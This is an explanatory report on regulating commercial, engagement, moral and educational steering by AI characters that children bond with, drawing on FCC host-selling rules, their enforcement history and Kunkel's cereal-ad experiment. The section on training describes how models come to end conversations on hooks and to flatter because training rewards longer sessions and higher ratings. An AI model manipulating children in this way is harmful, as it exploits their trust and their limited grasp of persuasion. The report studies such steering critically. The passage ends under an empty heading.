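# Limits on persuasion and agenda-steering by AI characters that children bond with

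## How children bond with characters, and how an AI character can steer them

An AI character is an AI system that speaks to a child as a named persona, such as a plush animal that chats at bedtime or a "friend" that a teenager sets up on a chat service. Children have long grown attached to characters in stories and on television, but an AI character can also answer them, draw on what they said last week and start a conversation. The company behind it can use those abilities to teach, but also to sell, keep the child talking or pass on opinions. US broadcasting rules have long addressed an older form of this problem by restricting host-selling, the use of a program's host or characters to sell products during or next to that program. Legislators and researchers are now working out what limits should apply to AI characters.

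Much of the debate concerns AI toys and companion chatbots. An AI toy is a physical toy that converses using a generative language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. A companion chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations; people use Replika and Character.AI in this way. People also confide in general-purpose assistants, so the distinction between these and companion chatbots is not sharp. The Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) rejected the distinction as a basis for policy in its *Supplementary Report* (2026) on chatbots and minors, reasoning that the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, whatever the product is called.

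### The bond with a character on a screen

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the one-sided version of the bond, which they called parasocial, to explain why audiences felt they knew the people on their screens. The encounter feels intimate to the viewer, but it is "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development" (Horton and Wohl, quoted in Banks, 2026, *Ghosting the Machine*). A parasocial interaction is a single encounter, while a parasocial relationship is a lasting emotional bond that can outlive any one broadcast. The character cannot know the viewer as a friend would. The viewer may grow fonder of the character for years, but those feelings don't change what the character does next, and the viewer can leave without obligation.

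The characters young children bond with are often animals or cartoons. Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review from a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, covers a survey in which Bond and Calvert asked parents about the favorite characters of children between six months and eight years old. The survey identified three components of the bond: the child finds comfort and security in the character, much as they would in a trusted adult; gives it human qualities; and believes it could exist in real life. Later work added a fourth, the belief that the character has needs, such as getting hungry or sleepy. Experimenters have since used similar measures to study characters that reply.

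Bond and Calvert also traced the attachment's growth to repeated viewing, parents' encouragement, and play with toys of the character. So the merchandise helps create the bond as well as resulting from it. Other studies in the same review found that young children learn a task better from a character they know and feel close to. This is a good reason to use a beloved character in a lesson, and an advertiser would want to use one for much the same reason.

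### What changes when the character answers

A character that replies does not fit the 1956 definition, and Banks concludes that researchers should stop calling such relations parasocial. Each turn in the conversation depends on the one before, both parties shape where it goes, and many systems adapt to the person using them. Banks partly accepts the objection that the warmth is a fiction designed by engineers, but answers that people who grow close to these systems know they are dealing with a machine and take that into account.

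In one study that the Digital Wellness Lab reviewed, children aged five and six lived with a smart speaker for two to three weeks. Afterwards, 11 of the 18 children described it as alive because it could talk or sounded like a person. Older children's views are more mixed. In another study, 65% of children aged 6 to 10 said that a digital assistant could be a friend, but 83% thought it acceptable to sell it. Younger children more often want the device's company when they are lonely. The reviewers suggest that a shift happens at around seven, though nobody has established a clear cut-off.

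Banks seems right about the structure of the exchange, but the part of the old definition that matters for persuasion, the 1956 performer's complete control, partly survives. An AI character's operator shares control of the conversation with the child but still decides the character's purpose, which subjects it may raise and what it stores, and the child sees none of those decisions. "Parasocial relationship" is therefore still a usable name for the child's side of the relationship, although the character now responds.

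Unlike television characters, AI characters can also remember a child and start conversations. A cartoon host says the same words to every viewer, while a chatbot with persistent memory can draw on earlier conversations to mention a child's dog by name or return to a fear the child confided days before. *Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025), an essay from UNICEF's research office, cites an experiment on a Reddit debate forum in which AI-written replies, tailored to each person's inferred traits, were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The experiment did not involve children, and the bots posed as human users, so it is weak evidence of how large any effect would be on a child who knows the character is a toy, but it makes it reasonable to worry about personalization. The essay adds that companion apps already send messages and voice notes unprompted, and that children may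 find these hard to resist, especially where refusing an offer is considered rude.

### When children recognize persuasion

Children need two skills to recognize an advertisement, and they acquire them years apart. The first is telling the ad from the program around it. Most children can do this quite well by about four or five, according to the encyclopedia entry *Children and Advertising*, though the entry also cites a 1988 study by Dale Kunkel in which host-selling made the task particularly difficult for young children. The second, harder skill is recognizing persuasive intent, which means understanding that the advertiser is trying to change what the audience wants, believes or does.

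The usual age for this second skill is eight. According to ScienceBlog's *TV ads lead to unhealthy habits in young*, the American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004) concluded that children under eight lack the cognitive development to understand that television advertising is meant to persuade, and tend to accept its claims as accurate.

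Other research puts full understanding later. *Children and commercial communications* (2014), an advertising-industry body's literature review, summarizes a study by Oates, Blades and Gunter of whether children mention persuasion when they talk about ads. None of the six-year-olds did, compared with a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds. The review also cites Bjurström, who placed fuller understanding at around 12 or later and whose work helped bring about Sweden's ban on television advertising to children under 12. The estimates probably differ partly because of how children were tested, since a child may sense that an advertiser wants something without telling a researcher. Overall, understanding seems rare before eight and uneven until about 12.

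All of these ages come from research on advertising, mostly television commercials, which are set apart from the program by a break and a change in pictures and music. No such break marks a remark that a character makes in conversation, so for an AI character the ages are more likely too low than too high. They also concern only selling. A child who understands what commercials are for may not have learned to ask why an AI friend keeps finding reasons to go on talking.

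The evidence on advertising and on AI companionship also covers different ages. The US broadcast rules apply to children 12 and under, which fits the research on persuasive intent. Evidence on minors and chatbots is limited, as JCOTS notes, and the evidence on companionship comes mainly from teenagers. A 15-year-old knows what an advertisement is, but the advertising studies do not show whether she applies that knowledge to a suggestion from an AI character she confides in.

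### How many children use them

Many children use AI before they turn 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots. When Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, 65% had used AI in their free time. Its research director gives the breakdown by age in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026): 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used it at least weekly, as did nearly half of the teenagers. These figures combine chatbots and companions, so they measure exposure and are weak evidence about attachment. Only 15% of the younger users and 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

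Surveys that ask narrower questions find smaller numbers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. So roughly one in four chatbot users had ever used them for casual conversation.

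Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, found more social use, but they questioned only teenagers who had already used a chatbot. Of these, 30% in the United States and 13% in France said they frequently used one to socialize. In the American group, 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend.

In the largest of the recent surveys, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

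None of these four surveys includes children under nine, who are the least able to recognize persuasion and make up many of the likely owners of talking plush toys. The closest figure the Digital Wellness Lab offers is from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, when 25% of American children aged eight and under interacted with a smart speaker often or sometimes.

### How an AI character comes to raise a topic

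Proactive steering occurs when an AI character raises a topic, suggestion or request that the child did not ask for, in a direction set by the character's design or training. Several technical methods can produce it, and a product may combine them.

The oldest method is the scripted line. Someone writes a sentence in advance, and the software plays it on a cue, such as a keyword, a time of day, or ten seconds of silence. Anyone who has the script can read exactly what the toy will say.

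With a language model, the operator (the company that builds the product on top of the model) doesn't have to script the character's lines. It places instructions before the conversation, where the child never sees them. These instructions set the character's name, its manner and the subjects to avoid, and they can also set aims, such as mentioning a show's new season whenever it fits. The model then words the mention differently for each child. JCOTS notes that even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given prompt. An inspector could read the instruction in a minute but would have to sample many conversations to learn what it does.

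With persistent memory, the software saves earlier conversations, or notes on them, and later feeds the relevant parts back to the model. A note that a child has a swimming lesson on Friday lets the character ask about it on Saturday. The note does not itself steer the child in any direction, but it provides personal details that every other method of steering can use.

An AI character needs additional software to start a conversation, because a language model produces text only when something triggers it. For a scheduled message, the operator's software runs a timer or a rule, such as two days without a visit, then prompts the model to write a greeting and delivers it as a notification or a voice note. When a character writes that it has missed the child, someone has decided that it should send messages after an absence.

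Training is the hardest route to see. Developers commonly refine a model by scoring sample replies and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. Suppose the score rises with session length, and a child types "goodnight". One reply wishes the child sweet dreams. Another does the same and adds that the character never said what was inside the cave. The second reply will keep children talking longer on average, so training favors it. Over many such comparisons, the model learns to end on a hook, although nobody wrote the hook or asked for one. A milder version can arise even when session length isn't scored. Vosloo and Aptel report that human reviewers give higher scores to models that flatter them somewhat, so training on those scores will produce a model that flatters.

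JCOTS lists prolonging conversations, flattery and weak ways of ending a chat among the design features associated with emotional and relational risks. It also found little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population, so the case against them rests on correlations, individual tragedies and inferences from incentives. A rule against telling a character to promote something covers scripts and instructions, but it misses habits produced by training, which show up only when someone measures the character's behavior over many conversations.

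### Four kinds of steering

An AI character can use a child's bond with it to steer the child for different purposes. For example, a plush fox called Pip might be talking with a six-year-old who has been to the beach. If Pip says that the new Pip Beach Set has a much better bucket and that Dad could order one, that is commercial steering. If the child says that dinner is ready and Pip replies that the story is just getting to the best part, that is engagement steering, which aims to make the child stay longer or come back. If the child mentions a fishing boat and Pip volunteers that people who catch fish are cruel and that good families vote to stop them, that is political or moral steering. If the child has collected seven shells and Pip asks how many would be left after a wave took two, that is educational steering.

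Treating these kinds of steering alike would produce bad rules. Regulators have decades of experience with selling to children and researchers have tested it, whereas engagement steering advertises nothing and may never mention money, even when the company earns more from every extra hour of use. Moral steering is hard to regulate because most parents want some of it (share with your sister, tell a grown-up if you are hurt) and disagree about the rest. Educational steering has the best claim to serve the child, but someone still chooses what to teach. Parents in one interview study that the Digital Wellness Lab reviewed liked the idea of a digital assistant that encouraged politeness but feared it would teach values at odds with their own. The kinds can also overlap, even in a single sentence. A spelling game that promises a prize for coming back tomorrow combines educational and engagement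 steering.

It also matters whether the child or the character raised the subject. If the child asks which film to watch and Pip names one, the child was expecting a recommendation, though it may still be commercial if a studio paid for it. If Pip brings up the film unasked, the child has no cue to expect a recommendation. Some cases fall in between. If a child asks for a bedtime story and Pip sets it in a real theme park, the park counts as proactive steering because the child didn't ask for it. A flat rule against starting topics would prohibit bringing up the park and the beach set, but it would also prohibit the question about the shells.

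## US broadcast rules on characters that sell and programs that are advertisements

US broadcast regulators have dealt almost entirely with commercial steering. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, caps advertising in children's programs and restricts host-selling, in which a program's characters advertise products. These rules do not apply to AI characters, but they are the longest-running test so far of limits on selling through characters that children trust.

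### Hot Wheels and the 1974 Policy Statement

In September 1969, ABC began showing a Saturday-morning cartoon, *Hot Wheels*, which shared its name with a line of toy cars Mattel had launched the year before. A rival toymaker, Topper, complained to the FCC that the cartoon was a half-hour commercial. The FCC told stations to log part of the show as advertising time, and ABC dropped it in 1971. Topper objected to the show itself, but the present rule covers only the ads that run during a show.

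In 1970, the campaign group Action for Children's Television asked the FCC to ban advertising from children's programs. The FCC refused, largely because advertising paid for the programs, but its 1974 Policy Statement accepted many of the group's claims about children. According to the FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000), the agency concluded that children trust commercial pitches more than adults do and "cannot distinguish conceptually between programming and advertising". It expected broadcasters to stop host-selling, separate programs from commercials, and follow the industry's voluntary limits of 12 minutes of advertising per hour on weekdays and 9.5 on weekends.

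The FCC did not make those limits a binding rule, and the campaigners sued. In *Action for Children's Television v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court upheld the Policy Statement, in effect approving the FCC's decision to rely on the industry's cooperation.

The FCC had based its children's policy on an agreement among competitors, a code run by the National Association of Broadcasters that limited advertising time. Such agreements are vulnerable to antitrust challenges, and in 1979 the Justice Department sued the association, arguing that the code's restrictions kept advertising time scarce and expensive. The case concerned television advertising in general and had little to do with children, but after a judge ruled against one of the code's provisions in 1982, the association abandoned the whole code.

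### Deregulation and the toy cartoons

In 1984 the FCC repealed its guidelines on advertising time in children's programs. It also declined to require a set amount of educational programming, trusting the market to supply it. The FCC later reported that, after these changes, advertising in children's programs increased and commercial stations aired markedly less educational material.

Toymakers brought their products to children's television at about the same time. *He-Man and the Masters of the Universe* (1983) featured Mattel's action figures, and *The Transformers* (1984) and *G.I. Joe* did the same for Hasbro. Successful children's shows had long led to toys, but for these shows the toy line came first and writers built the stories around it. Action for Children's Television complained that such shows were advertisements, much as Topper had in 1969, but this time the FCC rejected the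 complaint.

In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not properly explained why it dropped the limits on advertising time in children's programs. In 1988 Congress passed a bill to restore them, but President Reagan vetoed it. Congress then passed the Children's Television Act of 1990, which became law without President Bush's signature. The Act covers cable operators as well as broadcasters, and it requires the FCC to consider a station's compliance when the station applies to renew its license. Its weekend cap allows one more minute of advertising per hour than the voluntary cap of 1974.

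### The present rule

A station may air at most 10.5 minutes of commercial matter per hour of children's programming on weekends and 12 minutes per hour on weekdays. The limits cover programs originally produced and broadcast for children aged 12 and under. Commercial matter is mainly air time that someone has paid for to sell a product.

In 1991 the FCC adopted a narrow definition of a program-length commercial as a program associated with a product, in which commercials for that product air. A cartoon about a toy is therefore an ordinary program unless an ad for the toy runs during it, in which case the FCC counts the whole program as commercial matter.

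If a station airs a 30-minute cartoon on a Saturday with one 30-second ad for the cartoon's own toy, the FCC counts all 30 minutes as commercial time. The weekend limit is 10.5 minutes per hour, or 5.25 minutes for a half-hour program. According to Broadcast Law Blog, the violation is the length of the program minus the minutes allowed, so the station is 24.75 minutes over. An ad for an unrelated toy would have used only half a minute of the 5.25.

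Even a small connection between an ad and a children's program can turn the program into a program-length commercial. The FCC's *Commercial Limits in Children's Programming* (2003), a guide for parents, says this can happen with an ad for an unrelated cereal if the ad promotes a toy in the box that is related to the program. In 2010, Broadcast Law Blog reports, the FCC applied the rule to a *Pokémon* episode because a Nintendo commercial had shown, for one second, a game card with the letters "MON". In another case, the FCC proposed a fine of $70,000. Most of the violations came from a website's commercial, shown during *Yu-Gi-Oh*, that referred very briefly to *Yu-Gi-Oh* trading cards.

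Two older policies work alongside the time limits. The ban on host-selling covers commercials during a character's program and next to it. The separation policy requires a "bumper" of at least five seconds between program and ads, with words such as "and now a word from our sponsor". Suppose that Pip, the plush fox of the earlier examples, had a half-hour weekend television show instead. The rules would work like this:

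| What the station airs | How the FCC treats it |
|---|---|
| An ad for an unrelated puzzle during Pip's show, after a bumper | 30 seconds of commercial matter |
| An ad for a Pip doll during Pip's show | The whole 30 minutes is commercial matter |
| A cereal ad during Pip's show that promotes a Pip toy in the box | The whole 30 minutes is commercial matter |
| Pip recommending a theme park in a commercial during or next to his show | Prohibited host-selling |
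| Pip recommending the same park in a commercial during another show, hours later | 30 seconds of commercial matter |
| A show about Pip dolls, with no ad for them | An ordinary program |

The two theme-park rows show how much the FCC's policies depend on timing. A child who loves Pip at nine in the morning still loves him at noon, when he is allowed to advertise a theme park to her. The policies address the confusion of ads with programs, which Dale Kunkel's 1988 experiment examined, better than they address a child's trust in the character who is selling.

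### Websites, interactive television and toys that respond

The FCC came closest to regulating interactive media when stations began to show website addresses during children's programs. The FCC (2004) adopted a four-part test similar to one proposed by Sesame Workshop, the producer of *Sesame Street*. A station could show an address during a program only if the site offered substantial noncommercial content, was not primarily commercial, clearly labeled its commercial sections, and did not send children to a page used for selling. The FCC also barred stations from showing the address of any site that used the program's characters to sell.

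Broadcasters objected that this last ban was too broad. As written, it ruled out any site that sold a program's merchandise, even in a clearly marked shop. Industry groups and children's advocates negotiated a compromise, which the FCC accepted in *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (2006). Under the revised rule, a station may not show a website's address during or next to a program if the site's free pages about the program or its characters also sell products featuring one of those characters, or use one of them to actively sell products. The site may still have a separate shop, links to other companies' sites, and pages devoted to characters from several programs.

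The FCC justified this rule by saying that children trust characters and that advertisers could exploit that trust on a website as well as on the air. When accused of regulating the internet, the agency replied that it was regulating what stations showed on television. The rule did not cover websites that no children's program mentioned. The FCC's reasoning about trust would also apply to a talking toy, but its authority would not extend to one.

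The FCC put off deciding how to regulate interactive television. In 2004 it chose not to restrict links that viewers could select on the screen, because programs hardly used them and a ban might have prevented educational uses. It tentatively concluded that it should prohibit interactive features that took children from a program to commercial matter unless their parents had opted in, but it never adopted that rule. The FCC had already noticed that its limits counted minutes of air time, while a child who followed a link could spend any amount of time with the advertiser.

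The 2004 order also dealt with something close to engagement steering. Stations had not counted promotions for their own upcoming programs as advertising, because no sponsor paid for them. The FCC decided to count them, except those for educational children's programs, reasoning that a promotion brings the station a larger audience and so, presumably, higher advertising rates. By the same reasoning, a character that urges a child to come back tomorrow serves a commercial purpose if its maker earns more from longer use. Broadcasters said they would lose advertising sales, and in 2006 the FCC narrowed the kinds of promotion that counted.

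Toys that respond to a broadcast were an issue before the 1990 Act. In 1987 Mattel sold toy jets that reacted to light signals in the picture of *Captain Power and the Soldiers of the Future*. Children who owned one could shoot at the villains and be hit in return, while other children could only watch. REC Networks, a site about broadcasting rules, lists such toys among the practices that Congress expected the FCC to address in proceedings under the Act, but the rule on commercial limits does not mention them. Under that rule, the whole episode would count as advertising if a station ran an ad for the jets during the show. The signals alone would not count as advertising, even though they gave children a reason to want the jets.

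### The Hot Wheels fines of 2022 to 2024

The largest recent case also involved Hot Wheels. In November and December 2018, stations aired a commercial for a toy called the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage during the program *Team Hot Wheels*. Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of stations, had supplied the program, with the ads included, to its own stations and to other companies. According to Broadcast Law Blog, the ad ran 11 times over eight showings on more than 100 stations.

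In September 2022 all four FCC commissioners voted to propose fines. Sinclair's share was $2,652,000, according to TV Tech's *FCC Fines Broadcasters More than $3.3M for KidVid Violations*, and the FCC noted that it had fined or admonished the company 11 times in 17 years for program-length commercials. That record suggests that the earlier penalties had not led Sinclair to fix its procedures, though it is less damning for a company with dozens of stations. Many stations said the ads had run by mistake. The FCC replied that it had never accepted mistakes as an excuse, according to Next TV's *FCC Proposes Multimillion-Dollar Fines Against Sinclair/Nexstar/Cunningham Stations*.

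The commissioners no longer agreed by the time the FCC confirmed the fines. The order, *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation, et al* (FCC, 2024), imposed $3,334,000 in fines on 19 station groups. It passed 3 to 2 along party lines, according to a law firm's briefing, *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters* (Dickerson, Meltzer and Rigizadeh, 2024). The majority held that stations that had merely received the material from Sinclair were fully responsible for it, because responsibility always rests with the license holder.

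Brendan Carr, who had voted for the proposal in 2022, now dissented, objecting to counting each airing as a separate violation. According to the New York State Broadcasters Association's *FCC Fines More Than 100 of TV Stations Over Kids TV Violations*, he traced the ads to a technical error at one central facility, and such an error will always produce many airings. This objection would matter a great deal for AI characters, because one line in an operator's hidden instructions could produce a sales pitch in a million conversations. A regulator would have to decide whether to count that as one violation or a million.

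The other dissenter, Nathan Simington, challenged the FCC's power to issue fines. The Supreme Court had held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings, because the accused had a right to a jury trial. Simington vowed to oppose every fine until the FCC had formally determined the limits of its authority (Communications Daily, *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition*, 2024). The majority answered that the FCC issues its fines under a different kind of authority.

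### What has happened since

The government never collected most of the money. In June 2025, with Carr now chairman, Sinclair settled for $500,000, according to Communications Daily (2025). That was less than a fifth of its original fine, and the agreement published by the FCC (2025) also covered other investigations of the company. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2025) reports that in July the FCC settled with several smaller station owners and dropped their penalties. In August the FCC settled the Cunningham stations' part of the case.

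The Supreme Court answered Simington's question on June 4, 2026. In *FCC v. AT&T*, a case about phone companies' handling of location data, it ruled 8 to 1 that the FCC's fines do not violate the right to a jury trial, because companies do not have to pay them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a company that refuses to pay owes nothing unless the Justice Department sues within five years and wins before a jury, which must consider the facts afresh. Meanwhile, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The FCC can still issue fines, but companies now have more reason to wait and see whether the government sues.

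The advertising limits still stand, and the FCC enforces them, though slowly. On November 30, 2026, it settled with Entravision, a group of stations. *Entravision Settles with FCC Over Kidvid Violations* (Butts, 2026) reports that the stations had aired 15 minutes and 45 seconds of ads per hour during weekday showings of *Pokémon*. The FCC also found 48 violations in which Entravision had shown a commercial website's address during *Pocoyo*, a cartoon for young children. The address appeared for three seconds and led to a site that sold products related to the show, according to the Nevada Broadcasters Association's account of an earlier settlement with Univision over the same broadcasts. Univision paid $300,000, while Entravision agreed only to a two-year compliance plan with a compliance officer, staff training and a duty to report new violations within ten business days.

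The broadcasts in that case dated from 2016 to 2018, so children who were four when they watched *Pocoyo* were teenagers, or nearly so, by the time the case closed. The settlement cleared the way for 19 of Entravision's stations to renew their licenses. The need for renewal may give broadcasters a stronger reason to settle than the fines do, but it would not affect a toy company, which has no license to renew.

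### What the rules never covered

Broadcasters have these duties because the government lets them use the public airwaves. The FCC (2025) says their obligation to serve the public interest distinguishes them from cable companies and streaming services. The 1990 Act explicitly extended the advertising limits to cable, but neither Congress nor the FCC has extended them to streaming services, apps, websites in their own right, or toys. For these, the main federal check is the Federal Trade Commission's general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices.

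Meanwhile, children have moved to media the rules do not cover. The FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules* (2018) proposed looser requirements for educational programming, partly because children's programming had grown on cable channels, streaming services and the internet. Dickerson and colleagues, three lawyers, write that one of them has children who want a particular chocolate bar because a YouTube personality who sells it promotes it in his videos. On broadcast television, they write, that would lead to a fine.

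Even on television, the rules don't cover programs built around products. In 2010 the children's channel Nicktoons began showing *Zevo-3*, whose heroes had first appeared in advertising for Skechers shoes. Campaigners complained that the characters were advertisements, and that no child could be expected to distinguish their role in the show from their role in selling shoes. According to REC Networks, the FCC had taken no action by the end of 2011.

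A broader rule would be hard to write. *Sesame Street* also sells dolls, so a test based on whether a program promotes merchandise would cover both it and *Zevo-3*. A test based on whether the character or the product came first would separate them, but it would depend on the company's history, and children see a character they like and a doll of that character either way. The 1991 definition avoids the problem by requiring an actual commercial, which is easy to identify, but it permits a whole program to promote a product, which is more thorough promotion than a commercial.

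The same problem is more acute with an AI toy, because the child is already playing with the product when the first conversation begins. Almost anything that makes the character more lovable also makes its accessories and sequels easier to sell. A rule modeled on the 1991 definition would apply only when Pip mentioned the Pip Beach Set.

### Objections about free speech and cost

Broadcasters argued in 2006 that the website rule violated the First Amendment, exceeded the FCC's authority and was too vague to follow. The FCC answered the First Amendment claim by saying that the rule concerned commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than other speech. The government may restrict commercial speech if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The FCC said that its interest was protecting children from excessive advertising,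 and that the rule was narrow because stations could still show any website address in properly separated commercials or in programs for adults.

In the same order, the FCC defended its separate guideline on educational programming by arguing that broadcasting has less First Amendment protection than other media. That argument would not support a law on AI characters, which do not use the airwaves. The argument about commercial speech does not depend on the medium, so it could support a ban on a character's sales pitches. It would probably not support a ban on political remarks, and it is unclear whether asking a child to stay for one more story counts as commercial speech.

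The objections about cost had more success. One complaint was about lost advertising sales. Another came from the Ad Council, which produces public service announcements and said that stations had become reluctant to run its messages for fear of breaking the website rule. The FCC exempted announcements from nonprofits and government bodies. It did not let stations rely on their program suppliers' assurances that a website complied, saying it did not expect checking to be a burden. The equivalent for AI would be to hold a toymaker responsible for what its toy says even when another company built the language model. That would be more demanding, because a station can check a web page before showing its address, but a toymaker cannot check a toy's conversations before they happen.

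These complaints rest on the argument that persuaded the FCC in 1974, that without advertising there would be less money for children's programs. After 1984, stations had more advertising but aired less educational programming, which counts against a simple version of that argument. This does not show that limits on advertising improve programs, however, because the FCC dropped its advertising guidelines in the same year that it declined to set quotas for educational programming. Parents pay for AI toys and sometimes for a subscription, so a ban on sales pitches should threaten these toys less than it would a free television channel, although it would put more pressure on free apps.

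### Applying host-selling rules to a conversation

Some parts of the broadcast rules make little sense for an AI character. A limit on advertising minutes per hour depends on a schedule. A bumper depends on the program stopping and somebody else starting to speak, but if Pip both announces and delivers an advertisement, the child hears the same character throughout.

The ban on host-selling carries over to AI characters much better because it depends on who is selling. On television, it applies only during the character's program and right before and after it. An AI character is always in its own program, so the ban would cover every sales pitch it made. The company could still advertise to parents by email or on the product's box.

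The broadcast rules give no guidance on whether a character is selling when it answers a child who asks "which bucket is best?", because television viewers cannot ask a character questions. The rules give only partial guidance on enforcement. The *Team Hot Wheels* stations themselves disclosed the ads in their license renewal applications, which they could do because a station knows which commercials it ran. The operator of an AI character has no comparable list unless it records conversations, which creates a privacy problem, or tests the character regularly and keeps the results.

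Canada's *Broadcast Code for Advertising to Children* is stricter than the FCC about characters. Puppets, people and cartoon characters who are well known to children or appear on children's programs may not endorse or personally promote products at any time or during any program, whereas the FCC's restriction depends on when the commercial airs. They may appear briefly to set the mood of a commercial, but may not handle, consume or mention the product. However, the code exempts characters that an advertiser created, which may sell the products they were designed to sell. A fox that a toy company invented to sell toy foxes would seem to be exempt.

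## Experiments on cartoon characters in advertisements

When the FCC told broadcasters in 1974 to stop host-selling, in which a program's characters appear in ads shown during that program, almost nobody had tested its effects on children. The ban then left researchers with few such ads to study. After the broadcasting industry abandoned its advertising code in 1982, a growing number of stations began running them. In his doctoral dissertation, *Children's understanding of television advertising*, Kunkel (1984) compared children's reactions to the same ads with and without host-selling. He found that host-selling made the ads harder for children in both age groups to recognize as ads, but that only the older children wanted the product more.

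### Kunkel's experiment

Kunkel recruited 152 children from day care centers and schools around Los Angeles, 72 aged four or five and 80 aged seven or eight. Each child saw an 11-minute cartoon, a five-second bumper and a 30-second ad for a sugared cereal. In one ad, Barney Rubble eats all the Fruity Pebbles while describing them to his neighbor, Fred Flintstone. In the other, the Smurfs' cereal factory runs out of control and they eat what it has made. In the host-selling condition, Kunkel put the Flintstones ad after a Flintstones cartoon and the Smurfs ad after a Smurfs cartoon. In the comparison condition, he swapped the ads. Both conditions therefore used the same cartoons and ads, so an unusually funny ad could not explain a difference between them.

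A cartoon character sells the cereal in both conditions, so the results measure how much it matters that the child has just spent 11 minutes with that character, not how much a character adds to an ad.

Interviewers then questioned each child individually. They handed over five photographs, four from the cartoon and one from the ad, and asked the child to use them to retell the story. Next they pointed to the ad's photograph and asked whether it came from the show, a commercial or something else. To test whether the child recognized persuasive intent, they asked what the ad most wanted the child to do and offered three pictures: buying the cereal with a parent, eating it, or watching television. Finally, they asked how much the child would like the cereal and whether the child would ask for it at the store.

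| Outcome | Ages 4–5, host-selling | Ages 4–5, ads swapped | Ages 7–8, host-selling | Ages 7–8, ads swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated the ad from the story when retelling it | 24.2% | 31.3% | 42.1% | 63.9% |
| Called it a commercial when asked | 76.3% | 91.2% | 85.4% | 97% |
| Recognized persuasive intent (scale of 3 to 9) | 5.89 | 6.36 | 6.43 | 6.69 |
| Expected to like the cereal (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 4.94 | 4.61 | 4.23 |
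| Would ask a parent to buy it (1 to 4) | 3.68 | 3.82 | 3.66 | 3.18 |

### Telling the ad from the program

Kunkel had expected host-selling to confuse only the younger children, but in the story task the older children's performance fell more. The share of younger children who separated the ad from the story fell only slightly, from 10 of 32 without host-selling to 8 of 33 with it. The published version, *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (Kunkel, 1988), reports that both age groups were significantly less likely to recognize the ad with host-selling. His figures for the direct question support this. Those for the story task are less decisive, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 7% of the time, above the usual cutoff of 5%.

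The two tasks also gave very different results. Across both conditions, 91% of the older children called the ad a commercial when an interviewer offered them the word, but only 53% kept it out of the story unprompted. Kunkel suggests that some children apply the label to anything that shows a product, without understanding that an ad is separate from the story. The story task seems closer to a conversation with an AI character, where nobody prompts the child to identify advertising.

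Host-selling had no clear effect on how well children recognized that the ad was meant to persuade them. Both age groups scored slightly lower with host-selling, but the differences could be due to chance. Most children thought the ad was meant to get them to eat the cereal; only 17 of 71 younger children and 24 of 80 older ones first chose the picture of buying it.

Results like these depend heavily on which answers the test offers. Kunkel describes an earlier study in which 80% of children aged three to six correctly chose a picture of shopping over one of watching television. When Ballard-Campbell added a third picture, of a child playing with the advertised toy, only 13% of four-year-olds chose the shopping picture for both of the ads they saw.

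### Wanting the cereal

The most important result is that host-selling made the older children like the cereal more. Their rating rose from 4.23 out of 5 without host-selling to 4.61 with it, while the younger children gave the cereal 4.94 without it. The older children also became more willing to ask a parent to buy the cereal. Both increases were between 0.4 and 0.5 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary from child to child), a moderate effect. Host-selling therefore worked on the children who understood advertising better, and it left them about as keen on the cereal as the four- and five-year-olds.

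The younger children's scores fell slightly, but they may still be susceptible to host-selling. Without it, they had already rated the cereal almost as high as the scale allowed, so the experiment could hardly have detected an increase.

The statistical evidence that host-selling affected the two age groups differently is stronger for requests than for liking. For requests, chance would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time. Kunkel printed the same 1% for liking, but his test statistic corresponds to nearly 6%. Host-selling made little difference when children chose among three cereal boxes, with 67.1% picking the advertised brand after host-selling and 61.6% without it.

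The study has other limitations. All the interviewers had been in the room during the video, partly because the schools wanted more than one adult present, so they knew which version each child had seen and could have influenced the answers. The children watched in groups of up to four and may have affected one another's reactions, yet the analysis treats them as independent. They also gave their opinions within minutes of seeing the ad, whereas a child might normally wait days for the next trip to the store.

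### What the program did by itself

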